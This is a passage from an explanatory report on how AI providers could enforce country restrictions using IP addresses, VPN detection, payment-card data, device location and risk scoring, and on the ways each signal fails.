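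The type of network is another clue. A visitor who reaches a chat site from a hosting company's address is probably using some kind of proxy, because people do not usually browse from data centres. This test works badly for an API, because many ordinary API customers also send their requests from data centres. It also misses residential proxies, which are designed to route traffic through home internet connections.

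A provider may also notice many accounts behind one address, as with a busy VPN server, but mobile operators' shared addresses look much the same. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used the logs of a large content-delivery network to measure how common such sharing is. Traffic from many subscribers rises and falls smoothly over the day, unlike a single household's, which varies erratically from hour to hour. The researchers labelled an address as massively shared if the strongest cycle in its traffic lasted 24 hours and three simple waves together explained more than 70% of the variation. When they combined traffic from real single-subscriber addresses, the total consistently met both criteria once it included about 75 subscribers.

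Between 1% and 3% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, depending on the country, and these carried 25% to 54% of IPv4 traffic. Ordinary internet providers accounted for 82% of the massively shared traffic and cloud companies for 14%, much of it from proxy services. A rule that treated every massively shared address as a VPN would therefore affect phone users far more often than VPN users. The share of traffic from these addresses grew between January 2024 and October 2025. An internet standards document from May 2026 proposes a way for operators to declare which addresses they share, but Hsu and colleagues doubt whether many will.

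### Comparing delays

A more direct test compares the round-trip time to the address a server can see with the round-trip time to the user's browser. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user in India who reaches an American server through a VPN in Canada. The American server pings the address it can see, and the VPN server answers, with a round trip of 35 ms. The American server then sends a message through the open web page, which only the user's browser can answer. That message has to travel to India and back, which takes 250 ms. Without a proxy the two times would be close, so the 215 ms gap reveals the VPN.

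The provider compares different delays depending on the type of proxy. A VPN passes the user's connection through intact, so the provider compares the browser's response time with the time a ping takes. Some other proxies end the user's underlying network connection and open a new one to the provider. The provider can then compare the browser's response time with the time the new connection took to set up. When an address doesn't respond to pings, CalcuLatency sends probes inside the existing connection to get as close to that address as possible.

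Ramesh and colleagues set the detection threshold at a gap of 50 ms and ran 1,174 tests, partly on their own equipment with ten commercial VPNs and partly with volunteers in 37 countries. The test wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections, or 0.95%. With so few connections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.4%. The test also flagged another volunteer who reported a direct connection, but that person had apparently left Apple's Private Relay on without noticing.

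Of 964 VPN connections, 136 (14.1%) fell below the threshold and were missed. Among the volunteers' VPN connections, the share was 36.1%. The researchers report a lower miss rate of 2.9%, or 28 of the 964. That figure leaves out servers that were not where their VPN company claimed. It also leaves out cases in which the user and the VPN server were within 650 miles of each other, because the gap is then often too small to detect.

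That exclusion makes sense for the advertising fraud the researchers had in mind, where users pretend to be in a distant, better-paid market. It is harder to justify for country restrictions, because Belarus, Russia and China all border countries that AI providers serve. A user there can appear to be in a served country by connecting through a server a short distance away. The miss rate for country restrictions is therefore probably well above 2.9%, and it will vary with geography.

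Even a clear alarm shows only that the user is behind a proxy. By the delay bound, a gap of 215 ms means the user could be up to 21,500 km from the proxy. No two points on Earth are that far apart, so the user could be anywhere, and the provider still has to find out the country some other way.

CalcuLatency also needs a browser to answer its messages, so it doesn't work on software that calls an API, which has no web page open. A provider could instead time part of the exchange that sets up encryption, where researchers have found a similar gap. But this works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way from the user to the provider, with the proxy forwarding data it cannot read.

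Some relays end the user's encrypted connection themselves, read the request, and send their own request to the provider over a second connection. Services that pool accounts and resell access work this way. The relay answers the ping, sets up the network connection and completes the encryption handshake, so each delay the provider measures covers the same trip between the relay and the provider. The provider can't time the user's connection to the relay, so there is no gap between the delays to detect, however far away the user is.

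### Detecting residential proxies

Ali and colleagues also found that a proxy company can deliberately alter the timing of its traffic so that a test based on the delay gap misses most of the connections it would otherwise catch. They had not seen proxy companies do anything so sophisticated, probably because few services yet give them a reason to.

They built detectors that use more of the traffic's pattern, including packet sizes and the time between packets. For the version that a website or AI provider could run, they trained software on the first 20 packets of direct and relayed connections to 100 websites. It caught about 98% of the relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the direct ones.

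An error rate of 0.2% can still make a large share of alarms false, because most connections are direct. In one test, the researchers mixed 2,000 direct connections with 10 relayed ones. The software caught all 10 but also flagged 4 direct connections, so only 71% of its alarms were right. If only one connection in a thousand were relayed, the same error rates would make about two in three alarms false.

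These results come from one proxy company's app, with simulated browsing in a few network conditions. The researchers did not test the website version against a company that was trying to evade it, and they expected that altered timing would hurt it too. So 98% is better read as what is possible before proxy companies respond.

### What blocking every VPN would cost

A provider could refuse every VPN it recognises, but it would turn away many people who are entitled to access. Besides companies' remote staff, The Markup (2021) mentions activists hiding from government surveillance and people who don't want strangers on the same Wi-Fi to watch what they do. Shared Wi-Fi is a particular worry for travellers, who rely on hotel and airport networks. A consultant who lives in Toronto and uses a VPN in a Lisbon hotel would lose access, even though Canada and Portugal are both permitted countries.

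Suppose one in twenty of a provider's million legitimate customers uses a VPN. Blocking all VPNs would lock out 50,000 customers, compared with 1,000 of the same million in the earlier hypothetical example of database errors.

The effect of blocking VPNs on people under censorship depends on their country. Vietnam filters the internet, but all three AI companies serve it, so a provider that blocked VPNs would wrongly refuse a Vietnamese customer who uses one to read banned news. The companies bar people in China, so refusing VPN users there is what their rules require, but it also means that an American company closes one of the few routes these people have left around their own government's controls. Batke and Edelson cite estimates that about 30% of Chinese internet users used circumvention tools in 2015 and 2018 and closer to 3% in 2022, after a government crackdown, though they warn that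 such surveys are often small or unexplained. The Chinese government still approves certain tools so that foreign businesses can reach blocked sites, and it can almost certainly monitor what passes through them.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that services could use their method to penalise VPN users, most of whom want privacy or security. They propose using it as one of several fraud signals and running further checks on doubtful connections. An AI provider following this approach would let the consultant in Lisbon continue if the other account details matched a permitted country, and ask for more evidence if they didn't.

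## What a payment card says about where a customer is

A customer who connects through a VPN still pays with the same card, whose bank identification number (BIN) identifies the issuing bank's country.

### From card number to country

Card numbers follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 7812. They begin with the BIN, whose first digit indicates the type of issuer. Every Visa number, for example, starts with 4. The digits after the BIN identify the account, except the last, which is a check digit that software calculates from the others to catch typing mistakes.

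Until 2017 the standard gave the BIN six digits. On a sixteen-digit card with one check digit, that left nine digits for the account, enough for a billion accounts under each BIN. Few banks need that many, and the card networks were running short of six-digit numbers to assign. The 2017 edition lengthened the BIN to eight digits, which leaves seven for the account, enough for ten million accounts. Visa and Mastercard asked banks and processors to be ready for eight-digit BINs by April 2022.

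Card numbers rarely contain a country code, so software has to look up the BIN in a table, much as it does with an IP address. The card table has a better source than the registry records behind IP databases, because Visa or Mastercard assigned each BIN to a particular bank and passes that information to payment processors.

Errors are more likely in tables that other companies compile second-hand, or that still use six digits. One six-digit BIN covers a hundred eight-digit ones. If a banking group used some of those for its Singapore subsidiary and others for its Hong Kong one, a six-digit table would put both sets of cards in the same country. A provider using that table would then either refuse the Singapore customers or accept the Hong Kong ones. How often this happens is unclear. Nobody seems to have run a large independent test of BIN tables like the one Nabi and colleagues ran on IP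 databases.

### What the provider receives when a customer pays

Suppose a designer in Chicago subscribes to an AI chat site with a card from an American bank. She types the card number into a form on the provider's site, but the form usually belongs to a payment processor such as Stripe, which OpenAI chose to take payments for ChatGPT Plus. Her browser sends the number to the processor, so the provider may never see all of it. The processor looks up the BIN and sends a request through the card network to her bank. The bank checks the account and security code, may compare the address she entered with the one on file, and approves or declines the payment.

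| Check | Who carries it out | What the provider can receive | What it shows about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN lookup | The processor | The card's country, and whether it is credit, debit or prepaid | Which country the issuing bank is in |
| Address verification | The issuing bank | Match, no match or unavailable, separately for street and postcode | Whether the customer knows the address the bank has on file |
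| Cardholder approval, for example in a banking app | The issuing bank | Passed or failed | Nothing directly |
| Risk score | The processor | A number or a level such as "elevated" | Nothing directly |

In address verification, the bank generally compares only the digits in the address the customer enters with those in the address it has on file. For 1600 Example Avenue, Chicago 60614, it compares 1600 and 60614. For a British postcode such as M1 4BT, it compares 14. It does not compare the name of the country. A match shows that the customer knows the address on file, which could be a parent's house or a flat the customer left two years ago.

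Address verification works widely only in the United States, Canada and Britain. Banks in most other countries don't take part, so the provider receives "unavailable" rather than a mismatch. A provider that insisted on a match would turn away most customers in Germany, Brazil or Japan. The check isn't broadly supported in any of the places that all three AI companies exclude, so it can sometimes support a customer's claim to live in Chicago but can't identify a customer who lives in Shanghai.

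Processors build risk scores mainly to predict fraud, though the scores are easy to misread as evidence about location. A mismatch between card and IP address may raise the score, but processors regard someone in a restricted region who pays with their own card as a good customer.

All this evidence also dates from the moment of payment. A provider normally charges the saved card every month without asking the customer to do anything. If the designer moves to Shanghai in May, the June payment goes through the same way the April one did.

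### Three customers

Most people live in the same country as their bank, since banks usually ask for a local address to open an account. The exceptions matter because they include many of the people a country restriction is supposed to allow or block.

Suppose a Chinese student in Toronto pays with a card from a Shanghai bank. She is physically in Canada and doesn't work for a Chinese company, so Anthropic's regional rule shouldn't exclude her. A provider that refuses Chinese cards would wrongly block her, and OpenAI's warning about payment methods from unsupported places suggests that OpenAI would refuse her card. Roughly a million Chinese students are abroad, mostly in countries that AI companies serve. Many open a local bank account soon after they arrive, so the problem may last only a few weeks for each student. A card check would also fail to detect a Canadian student in Shanghai who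 uses a Canadian card, possibly for a whole degree.

Someone who has emigrated may have cards from two countries, so the result of a card check can depend on which card they use, even if their location hasn't changed. For example, a man who moved from Hong Kong to Manchester might have a British card that passes every check and a Hong Kong card that places him in a restricted region. Anthropic's 2025 advice to match the billing address to the card doesn't help him much when he uses the Hong Kong card. If he enters his Manchester address, the countries don't match. If his bank still has his old Hong Kong address and he enters that, they match, but Anthropic doesn't serve Hong Kong.

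The hardest of the three to catch is a resident of Moscow with a card from a bank in Kazakhstan, a country all three companies serve. He opened the account in person, the card's BIN correctly identifies the bank's country as Kazakhstan, and the bank approves the payment because the account has enough money. A better BIN table would not help, because the card data are already correct. Only other evidence, such as a Russian IP address, could suggest that he is in Russia.

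### Payments that don't reveal a card's country

Many customers never give the AI company a card because free tiers don't require one. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, found that most major companies selling access to models had a permanent free tier, typically open to anyone with a disposable email address. One company she compared also required a verified phone number. Most of these tiers offered open-weight models well short of the frontier, but a search company also offered small models from Anthropic and OpenAI without requiring an account. A provider can reduce the problem by keeping its best models for paying customers, which it already has commercial reasons to do.

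When a customer subscribes inside a phone app, Apple or Google often takes the payment. The AI company can learn which country's app store the customer used, but not the card's BIN. The store account's country is some evidence of where the customer is, because the store does its own checks on payment methods. But the account may have a balance from gift cards, and the customer can carry the phone to another country.

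Prepaid cards have a BIN, and the processor can usually tell the provider that a card is prepaid. But some are sold over the counter, and the issuing bank may know nothing about who uses them. European Union rules cap each online payment with an anonymous prepaid card at €50 to limit money laundering, but a basic AI subscription costs only about €20 a month. Refusing all prepaid cards would stop customers from using them to get around country restrictions, but it would also exclude people who have no bank account or prefer not to leave a card on file.

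A virtual card is a number that a bank or payment company generates for use online, sometimes for a single purchase. Its BIN belongs to the issuing bank, even if another company offers the card. If a payment company in Berlin issues cards through a partner bank in Lithuania, a German customer appears to have a Lithuanian card. This doesn't matter if the AI provider serves both countries, but it weakens the assumption that a customer lives in the same country as the bank that issued their card.

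A large business customer may pay an invoice by bank transfer, which leaves the provider with a contract and a company name. These identify the customer better than a BIN does, but they don't show where its staff are. One card in London can also pay for a team subscription used by colleagues in several countries. If a company buys Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, the platform collects the money and keeps the billing record, so Anthropic depends on the platform's checks.

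### When somebody else pays

A third party can also pay the provider on the user's behalf. Fishbein describes services that accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an ordinary provider account for the customer. The provider sees the service's payment but can't trace it to the customer. She thinks these accounts "burn quickly" once a provider detects abuse. However, she was studying hackers, whose requests can give them away. An account used by someone in a restricted region for help with a spreadsheet might last much longer, because those requests wouldn't look suspicious. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells security products, and she doesn't estimate how many people pay this way. Some sellers also resell the funded accounts.

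Gifts can separate the payer from the user without any such service. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (2026) reported that attackers who take over an AI account with a saved card can use the card to buy gifts, bypass two-factor authentication and have the purchases pass as legitimate. The card belongs to the victim, so its country is not evidence of where the recipient is. A legitimate gift from someone in Boston to a relative in Minsk would look much the same to the provider.

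Thieves may not need to make a payment. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Anthropic began locking people out of Claude accounts in August 2026 after malware had stolen their login sessions. A thief with a stolen session can use an account that the victim has already paid for with a card that passed every check. The payment record sometimes contains a hint. A Californian found charges in euros on his Chase bank account and traced them to his Claude account, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026). Anthropic said the Claude app itself was not the cause. Euro charges on an American card are unusual, but an American who has moved to Lisbon could also produce them.

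API keys raise the same problem for software, because the provider bills the key's owner, whoever uses it. Fishbein searched a large public collection of files submitted for malware checks and found 647 different keys for AI services. Only three still worked, all for Google's Gemini. She thinks providers scan the collection and cancel the keys they find. Servers left open to the internet were a bigger weakness. About 24% of the hosts running one popular model-serving program were passing requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with working keys. A stranger who used such a server would appear to the provider under its owner's account and IP address, so the card and the address would both indicate the owner's location rather than the stranger's.

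The use of a stolen card number tends to be discovered when someone disputes the charge, often weeks later. Borrowed cards, gifts and paid intermediaries don't lead to disputes, because everyone involved has agreed to the payment. Fraud records will therefore overstate the share of evasion that involves theft.

Payment data can link accounts to each other even when the data don't reveal a customer's country. Payment processors can give a provider a consistent identifier for each card number without revealing the number. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns to extract Claude's abilities for use in rival models. SecurityBrief Asia reported that in the campaign Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which involved more than 150,000 exchanges, the accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. A shared card doesn't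 show that anyone is in China, and a family or a small firm may also share one. But a provider that has identified one account in a campaign can use the card to look for others, until the operator starts using a separate card for each.

Anthropic has told investors that its controls sometimes fail. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, includes export controls among the company's risks. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic reports that its compliance measures "have not always been effective", that it has voluntarily disclosed noncompliance, and that third parties have circumvented its controls. These statements deserve more weight than much of the language in such filings, where companies list every conceivable risk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They describe things that have already happened, and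 investors can sue over false ones.

### The Russian card cut-off

Payment can also be a barrier even when no one uses it to estimate a location. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia. Within days, Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites. They still worked inside Russia, because a company owned by the Russian central bank had handled domestic card payments since 2015. When OpenAI started selling ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, someone in Moscow with only Russian cards could not pay for it directly, whatever their IP address.

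The networks could do this reliably because a card payment identifies both the issuing bank and the merchant. They refused payments from Russian banks to foreign merchants, and from foreign banks to merchants in Russia. Neither a VPN nor the cardholder's location affected whether a payment was refused. A Russian who had left for Tbilisi could no longer use a Russian Visa card there, while a German living in Moscow could still pay an American website with a German card, since neither the bank nor the merchant was in Russia.

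Russians who wanted to pay foreign companies therefore needed a bank account in another country. In 2022 many travelled to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia and other nearby countries to open one, and travel agencies sold trips for the purpose. Some banks responded by asking for a local tax number or proof of residence. Cards from Russia's own network, Mir, were little help because American AI companies don't accept them, and several Turkish and Kazakh banks stopped accepting them in September 2022 after a warning from the US Treasury.

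The cut-off probably worked well against people who would have bought a subscription on impulse with the card they already had. It worked much less well against anyone who had a relative abroad, could afford a trip or had an intermediary willing to pay for them. There is no reliable count of how many Russians found one of these routes, and fewer still would have done so just to use an AI model. But someone who already has a working Kazakh card for hotels and software can use it for an AI subscription with no extra effort.

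The card networks haven't cut off China. Chinese banks issue Visa and Mastercard cards that work on foreign websites, so an AI company has to refuse those cards itself. Doing so also blocks a student in Toronto who pays with a Chinese card, and it doesn't stop a well-funded laboratory in Beijing from paying through a subsidiary's bank in Singapore.

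## What phones, computers and phone numbers can report about location

Unlike a saved card, a subscriber's phone can usually show where they are now to within a few metres, and a VPN doesn't change that measurement. But the provider receives the location only if the subscriber uses its app or website and agrees to share it, and the provider can't be sure that nobody has falsified it.

### Satellites, Wi-Fi networks and masts

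GPS satellites continuously broadcast the time and their own positions. A phone notes when each signal arrives. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite:

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time − error of the phone's clock)

The phone needs signals from at least four satellites because it has to calculate four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its cheap clock. Satellite signals travel in nearly straight lines, unlike a ping through cables, so the phone gets a position rather than an upper limit on distance. That position is typically accurate to within about 5 metres under open sky. The error can exceed 50 metres among high-rise buildings, but a country check needs far less precision than that.

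Indoors, a phone may receive no usable satellite signal, so it relies on Wi-Fi and mobile networks, as Community Health Maps' *How Accurate is the GPS on my Smart Phone?* (2014) explains. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts an identifier that nearby phones can pick up without joining the network, and Apple and Google keep large databases of where these routers are. According to *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024), a device using Google's system sends the identifiers and signal strengths of at least two routers, and Google's server returns the device's position. Apple's server returns the locations of the routers, along with up to 400 others nearby, and the device calculates its own position.

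*Buy it Now, Track Me Later* (2025) reports that Apple's stated accuracy for a router's location is typically 20 to 30 metres. It also found that a router that has been offline takes about 30 days to enter Apple's database. If a family takes its router from Hong Kong to Manchester, the database could therefore still list it in Hong Kong for a while, though the neighbours' routers would normally outweigh the outdated entry.

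Mobile masts give a coarser position, accurate to a few hundred metres in a city and several kilometres in the countryside. But each mast also broadcasts a country code, which can correct IP geolocation errors caused by roaming. The Chinese visitor's phone in Paris, for example, is connected to a French mast. Android apps can read the current network's country without asking for location permission. iPhone apps have no equivalent.

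### What an app can ask for and what the user can refuse

Apps on iPhones and Android phones must ask before they read the phone's position. The user can refuse, allow access only while the app is open, or share an approximate area a few kilometres across. That area is enough to identify the country, except near a border. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) notes that Android's approximate location draws on Google's Wi-Fi database. Websites ask through the browser, and if the user agrees, the page receives a latitude, a longitude and an estimated error in metres.

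Most desktop computers have no satellite receiver, so the browser estimates location from nearby Wi-Fi networks. If the computer has no Wi-Fi either, the browser may fall back on the IP address. A provider that treated this result as independent evidence would count the IP address twice, and a VPN would mislead it both times. A very large estimated error suggests that the location came from the IP address.

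A provider could block anyone who doesn't share their location, but declining to share it is poor evidence that someone is in a restricted region. Many people routinely deny location access to apps that don't obviously need it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce has a further reason not to attach a street address to the conversation.

### Phone numbers, clocks and languages

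Some weaker clues need no location permission. To verify a phone number, the provider texts a code to it and the user types the code in. This shows that the user could receive texts at that number when they signed up. It doesn't show where they were, because phones can receive texts abroad.

A phone number's country can be misread. Russia and Kazakhstan share the code +7, so a provider has to check the next digit to tell a restricted country from one that all three companies serve. People may also keep their numbers when they move. A Russian who has moved to Tbilisi may keep a Russian number because banks and relatives still use it, and a provider that accepts only numbers from supported countries will wrongly refuse it. Someone who returns to Moscow after living in Tallinn can keep an Estonian number and pass the check. Some services also rent out numbers for receiving texts online, so a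 number may not belong to a phone the user has.

Web pages can normally read the name of a computer's time zone, such as "Asia/Shanghai" or "Europe/Minsk", from the browser. The name is more useful than the hour, since China shares its clock time with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A VPN doesn't change this setting, so a Frankfurt IP address combined with a Minsk time zone justifies a closer look. But a Belarusian contractor on a work trip to Frankfurt could produce the same combination by leaving a laptop on home time. Anyone who wants to hide their location can change the setting, so the check works best on people who use a VPN for some other purpose and have never thought about their time zone.

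Browsers also send a list of preferred languages with each page request, but this is the weakest clue to location. Singapore uses simplified Chinese characters, and large communities in Kazakhstan, Latvia and Israel speak Russian. A language setting is better evidence of where people or their parents grew up than of where they are. If a provider treated certain languages as suspicious, emigrants from restricted countries would face extra checks wherever they lived, even though Anthropic's regional rule doesn't exclude people for their origin.

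### How a reported position can be false

An app receives the phone's position from the operating system as a few numbers. Apple and Google both provide ways to simulate a position so that developers can test how an app behaves in other places. A modified phone or app can also replace the real numbers. On a website, the code that asks for the position runs in the user's browser, where the user can alter it.

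New Jersey allows online gambling only by people inside its borders, but a gambler in Nevada lost $29 on the Hard Rock casino's site after changing data in the browser so that the site placed them in New Jersey. In 2019, the state's gambling regulator fined the technology company behind the site $25,000, according to Associated Press (2019), because it had not made sure that its server, rather than the browser, made the final decision about location.

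Satellite signals can be false too. Armies transmit imitation GPS signals to confuse drones and missiles, and ordinary phones pick them up. In 2024 phones in Tel Aviv showed their owners at Beirut's airport, although the owners weren't trying to deceive an app.

### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a provider check that a message comes from its own unmodified app on a genuine device. Apple calls its version App Attest. The app first creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the private key stays inside a protected part of the phone's processor. The provider's server sends a random, single-use challenge, and Apple certifies the public key in a statement tied to that challenge. The server checks Apple's signature and stores the public key. The app can then sign its requests. Each signature includes a counter that must be higher than the last, so nobody can record a request and send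 it again.

According to Apple, this establishes that the device and the app are genuine and that nobody has altered the message. The signed statement has no field for location. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists its contents, which include the app's identity and version, the key, the counter and how the user got the app.

Google's equivalent for Android, Play Integrity, does not report location. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists verdicts on the app, the device and whether the user got the app from Google's store, plus optional verdicts on matters such as malware. One optional verdict could help detect users who hide their location, because it shows whether another app could be controlling the phone.

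Attestation can still make a reported position more trustworthy. If a chat app includes the phone's position in a signed request, the server can verify that the genuine app sent the position and that nobody changed it on the way. The server can't verify that the position was correct when the app received it, and a phone that picks up false satellite signals will sign a false position. Even a correct position doesn't show where the person asking the questions is, since the phone's owner may be in Vilnius typing them in for a cousin in Minsk.

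Google also warns that large-scale abusers "commonly generate valid attestation results from real devices" and pass them to bots. Both companies supply counts that help detect such phones. Google's covers the past hour, and Apple's shows approximately how many keys a device has certified over 30 days. Apple's *Sécurisez vos apps avec App Attest* recommends using its count to spot a compromised device that acts as a broker. A phone that provides results for only one relative would not stand out on either count.

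Some honest users have phones that fail attestation. Google announced on the Android Developers Blog (2025) that it was adding prompts to help people whose phones don't meet the standard. These won't help someone in Germany with a recent Huawei phone, which can't pass because it comes without Google's services.

### How licensed gambling sites check location

US states that license online gambling probably make the strictest everyday civilian use of device location. A casino's licence covers only players inside the state, and New Jersey's border runs along the Hudson River opposite Manhattan. An IP database that is reliable only about countries can't establish which side of that border a player is on.

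New Jersey's *Internet and Mobile Gaming* rules require a gambling site to detect a player's physical location at login and then as often as the operator's approved plan specifies. If the player is outside the permitted area, the system must refuse bets until they return. Players must agree to location monitoring, may not let anyone else use their account, and must re-enter their password after 15 minutes of inactivity. For a separate category of gambling that is legal only on a casino hotel's property, the rules allow bets from the swimming pool but not from the parking garage.

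The rules don't specify how often a site must check, which depends on the approved plan. An earlier draft would have required a new check every hour, according to Ifrah Law (2013).

*NJ Online Gaming Review* (2015), a set of slides prepared for a New York State Senate committee, compares New Jersey's methods of locating players with those of other states. New Jersey let casinos locate players mainly by Wi-Fi, backed by checks for proxies and for software for controlling a computer remotely. Nevada and Delaware had used IP addresses plus text messages, and online state lotteries and racetracks had used IP addresses alone.

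The published error rates all date from the first months of legal online gambling in New Jersey. They come from GeoComply, which supplied location checks to 10 of the state's 11 licensed sites.

- In November 2013 its chief executive, Anna Sainsbury, put wrongful rejections at about 10% of users who really were in the state, as Associated Press' *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey* (2013) reported.
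- Online Poker Report's *NJ iGaming Geolocation Success Rate at 95%, Says GeoComply CEO Anna Sainsbury* (2014) gave a success rate of 95% two months later. This doesn't translate directly into 5% wrongful rejections, since some failed attempts may have come from people outside the state.
- GeoComply said that 90% of players near the state's borders could pass, according to GeoComply's *NJ Officially Gets Online Gambling*.

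The 10% figure is more telling than the 95% because GeoComply had every reason to present its product well. Some rejections had trivial causes. The Associated Press described one would-be gambler who only needed to turn on his computer's Wi-Fi. Others occurred because several technology companies had deliberately set their electronic fences back from the state line to keep out players in New York and Pennsylvania. Phones and Wi-Fi databases have improved since then, so the rejection rate is probably lower today, but there seems to be no independent measurement.

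A failure in Massachusetts gives a rare view of the people such a system normally stops. In memos, staff at the state's gambling regulator alleged that the betting company BetMGM spent about 14 hours on 23 October 2025 accepting bets it should have refused (Mullan, 2026, *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*). These allegations are not final findings.

| Whom BetMGM should have refused | Accounts | Bets | Total staked |
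|---|---|---|---|
| People in other states where BetMGM has a licence | 9 | 17 | $392 |
| People in places where it has no licence | 56 | 109 | $4,936.59 |
| People in Massachusetts but too near the border | 3 | 3 | $66 |
| People in Massachusetts with a modified device or suspect software | 25 | 190 | $15,565.42 |

Of these 93 accounts, 28 belonged to people who were in Massachusetts, and those 28 placed about three-quarters of the money. On a normal day the system would have refused them too, because the positions their devices reported were unreliable. Some may have had innocent reasons for using the software, but others may have been letting someone elsewhere control the device.

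People have also got past working location checks. In 2019 New Jersey ordered a Californian, Vinh Dao, to give up more than $90,000 from accounts he had funded and gambled with from outside the state. It was apparently the largest such case in over five years of legal online betting, according to a report carried by iNFOnews.

In a case from August 2026 that required no technical trick, the sports commentator Bill Simmons gave his login for the betting site FanDuel to his daughter's boyfriend, according to *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026). The person who placed the bets for him was in Massachusetts, so a correct location check would have passed. Mullan reported that FanDuel counted 22 bets worth $21,800 over three days. The case came to light because Simmons described it on his podcast.

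### What a chat app could copy

An AI provider could build much of this into its phone app. The app could request the phone's approximate position at login and at intervals afterward, then sign the result and send it to the provider's server, where the access rules would be applied. Repeated checks would detect that the Chicago designer had moved to Shanghai after subscribing. They would also show that the Chinese student was in Toronto, even if her phone number and payment card were both Chinese.

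Requiring device location could turn away many legitimate customers. If a chat provider with a million legitimate customers had GeoComply's 2013 rejection rate, it would refuse 100,000 of them, twice as many as in the earlier example of blocking every VPN. A provider should be able to refuse fewer, because it needs to know only the country and few of its customers live near a restricted region. Its failures would come mostly from computers without Wi-Fi, phones that can't pass attestation and people who decline to share their location. That last group could be large, because a chatbot user may switch to a rival that doesn't ask for location, whereas a gambler accepts tracking as a condition of betting legally.

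Copying the geofence set back from the border would be harder to justify. Even a narrow buffer would cut off much of Narva, an Estonian city of about 50,000 people directly across a river from Russia.

Any provider that adopted these checks would still miss arrangements like Simmons's. Using a go-between is easier with an AI model than with betting, because the user doesn't have to trust anyone with money. Someone in Minsk can get an answer by sending the question to a friend in Vilnius, who asks the model.

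### Why none of this reaches an API

These methods work only if the user's device communicates directly with the provider, which it usually doesn't when the model is accessed through an API. Suppose a company in Nairobi sells a homework app built on a frontier model. A student's phone sends a question to a server the company rents in an Irish data centre, and the server forwards it to the provider. The provider receives an Irish IP address, the company's account key and the text. It doesn't receive the phone's position, the mast it is connected to, its time zone or its language unless the company passes them on.

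The provider could require the company to report each student's country. An honest company could check this as well as the provider could, but a dishonest one could write "Kenya" in every request, and the provider would have no way to test whether that was true. Attestation in its usual form wouldn't solve this, because Apple vouches for the Nairobi company's app to that company's own server, not to the provider. The provider could insist on issuing the challenges itself, but that would work only for customers with a phone app. A program that sorts a firm's invoices overnight, for example, has no user present whose location could be checked.

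New Jersey's gambling rules forbid players from using bots or other automated software, so there should be a person with a device behind every bet. An API exists to serve automated software, so a provider that adopted the same rule would have to shut down its API.

Coding assistants are a partial exception. The provider often writes the program that runs on the developer's laptop, so the program can report the time zone, and App Attest now covers Macs running macOS 27, the latest version. But developers also run these tools on rented servers, which lack the Apple hardware that App Attest requires and have no nearby Wi-Fi networks that could be used to estimate their location. And if the developer has an ordinary API key, any other program can use it to send the same requests.

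## Combining the signals and choosing a threshold

For most accounts, a provider has several weak clues to the customer's location, such as a data-centre IP address, a card from another country and a laptop set to a third country's time zone. No single clue is conclusive, so the provider has to combine them, usually into a risk score, and decide how high a score justifies turning someone away.

### How a score adds up evidence

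Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest when written in odds. If 2% of accounts belong to barred users, there are 2 barred users for every 98 entitled ones, so the odds that a given account is barred are 1 to 49. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common the evidence is among barred users than among entitled ones:

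odds after = odds before × (share of barred users who show the evidence ÷ share of entitled users who show it)

A clue that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however suspicious it looks. A clue with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Many risk scores add points instead of multiplying. This is the same calculation in logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If zero points means even odds and each added point doubles the odds, an account starts at −5.6 points (odds of 1 to 49), and a clue with a ratio of 8 adds 3 points.

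Software that learns from past cases may never calculate these ratios explicitly, but its scores still need checking. Of the accounts it rates as 80% likely to be barred, about 80% should turn out to be barred. An AI provider can't easily check this, because it seldom learns which of the users it let in were barred.

### An invented example

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20,000 belong to barred users. Its software flags accounts that seem to use a VPN. This catches 80% of the barred users but also 10% of everyone else, including staff behind company gateways and travellers on hotel Wi-Fi. The provider tries a stricter rule that flags an account only if it also has a payment card from the restricted region. Among the accounts flagged for VPN use, 10% of those belonging to barred users have such a card, compared with 0.5% of the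 rest.

| Rule | Barred users caught | Entitled customers caught | Share of flags that are correct | Share of all barred users caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN flag | 16,000 | 98,000 | 14% | 80% |
| VPN flag and restricted-region card | 1,600 | 490 | 77% | 8% |

Bayes' rule gives the same *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, without counting accounts. The VPN flag is eight times as common among barred users (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds that a user is barred from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%. The card is 20 times as common among them (10% against 0.5%) and raises the odds further to 160:49, or 77%.

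The VPN flag is a fairly good signal, but it does badly because entitled customers outnumber barred users 49 to 1. The card rule is much more precise, but 18,400 barred users get past it. The 490 people it wrongly catches would include students like the one in Toronto with a Shanghai card, if they used a VPN on campus.

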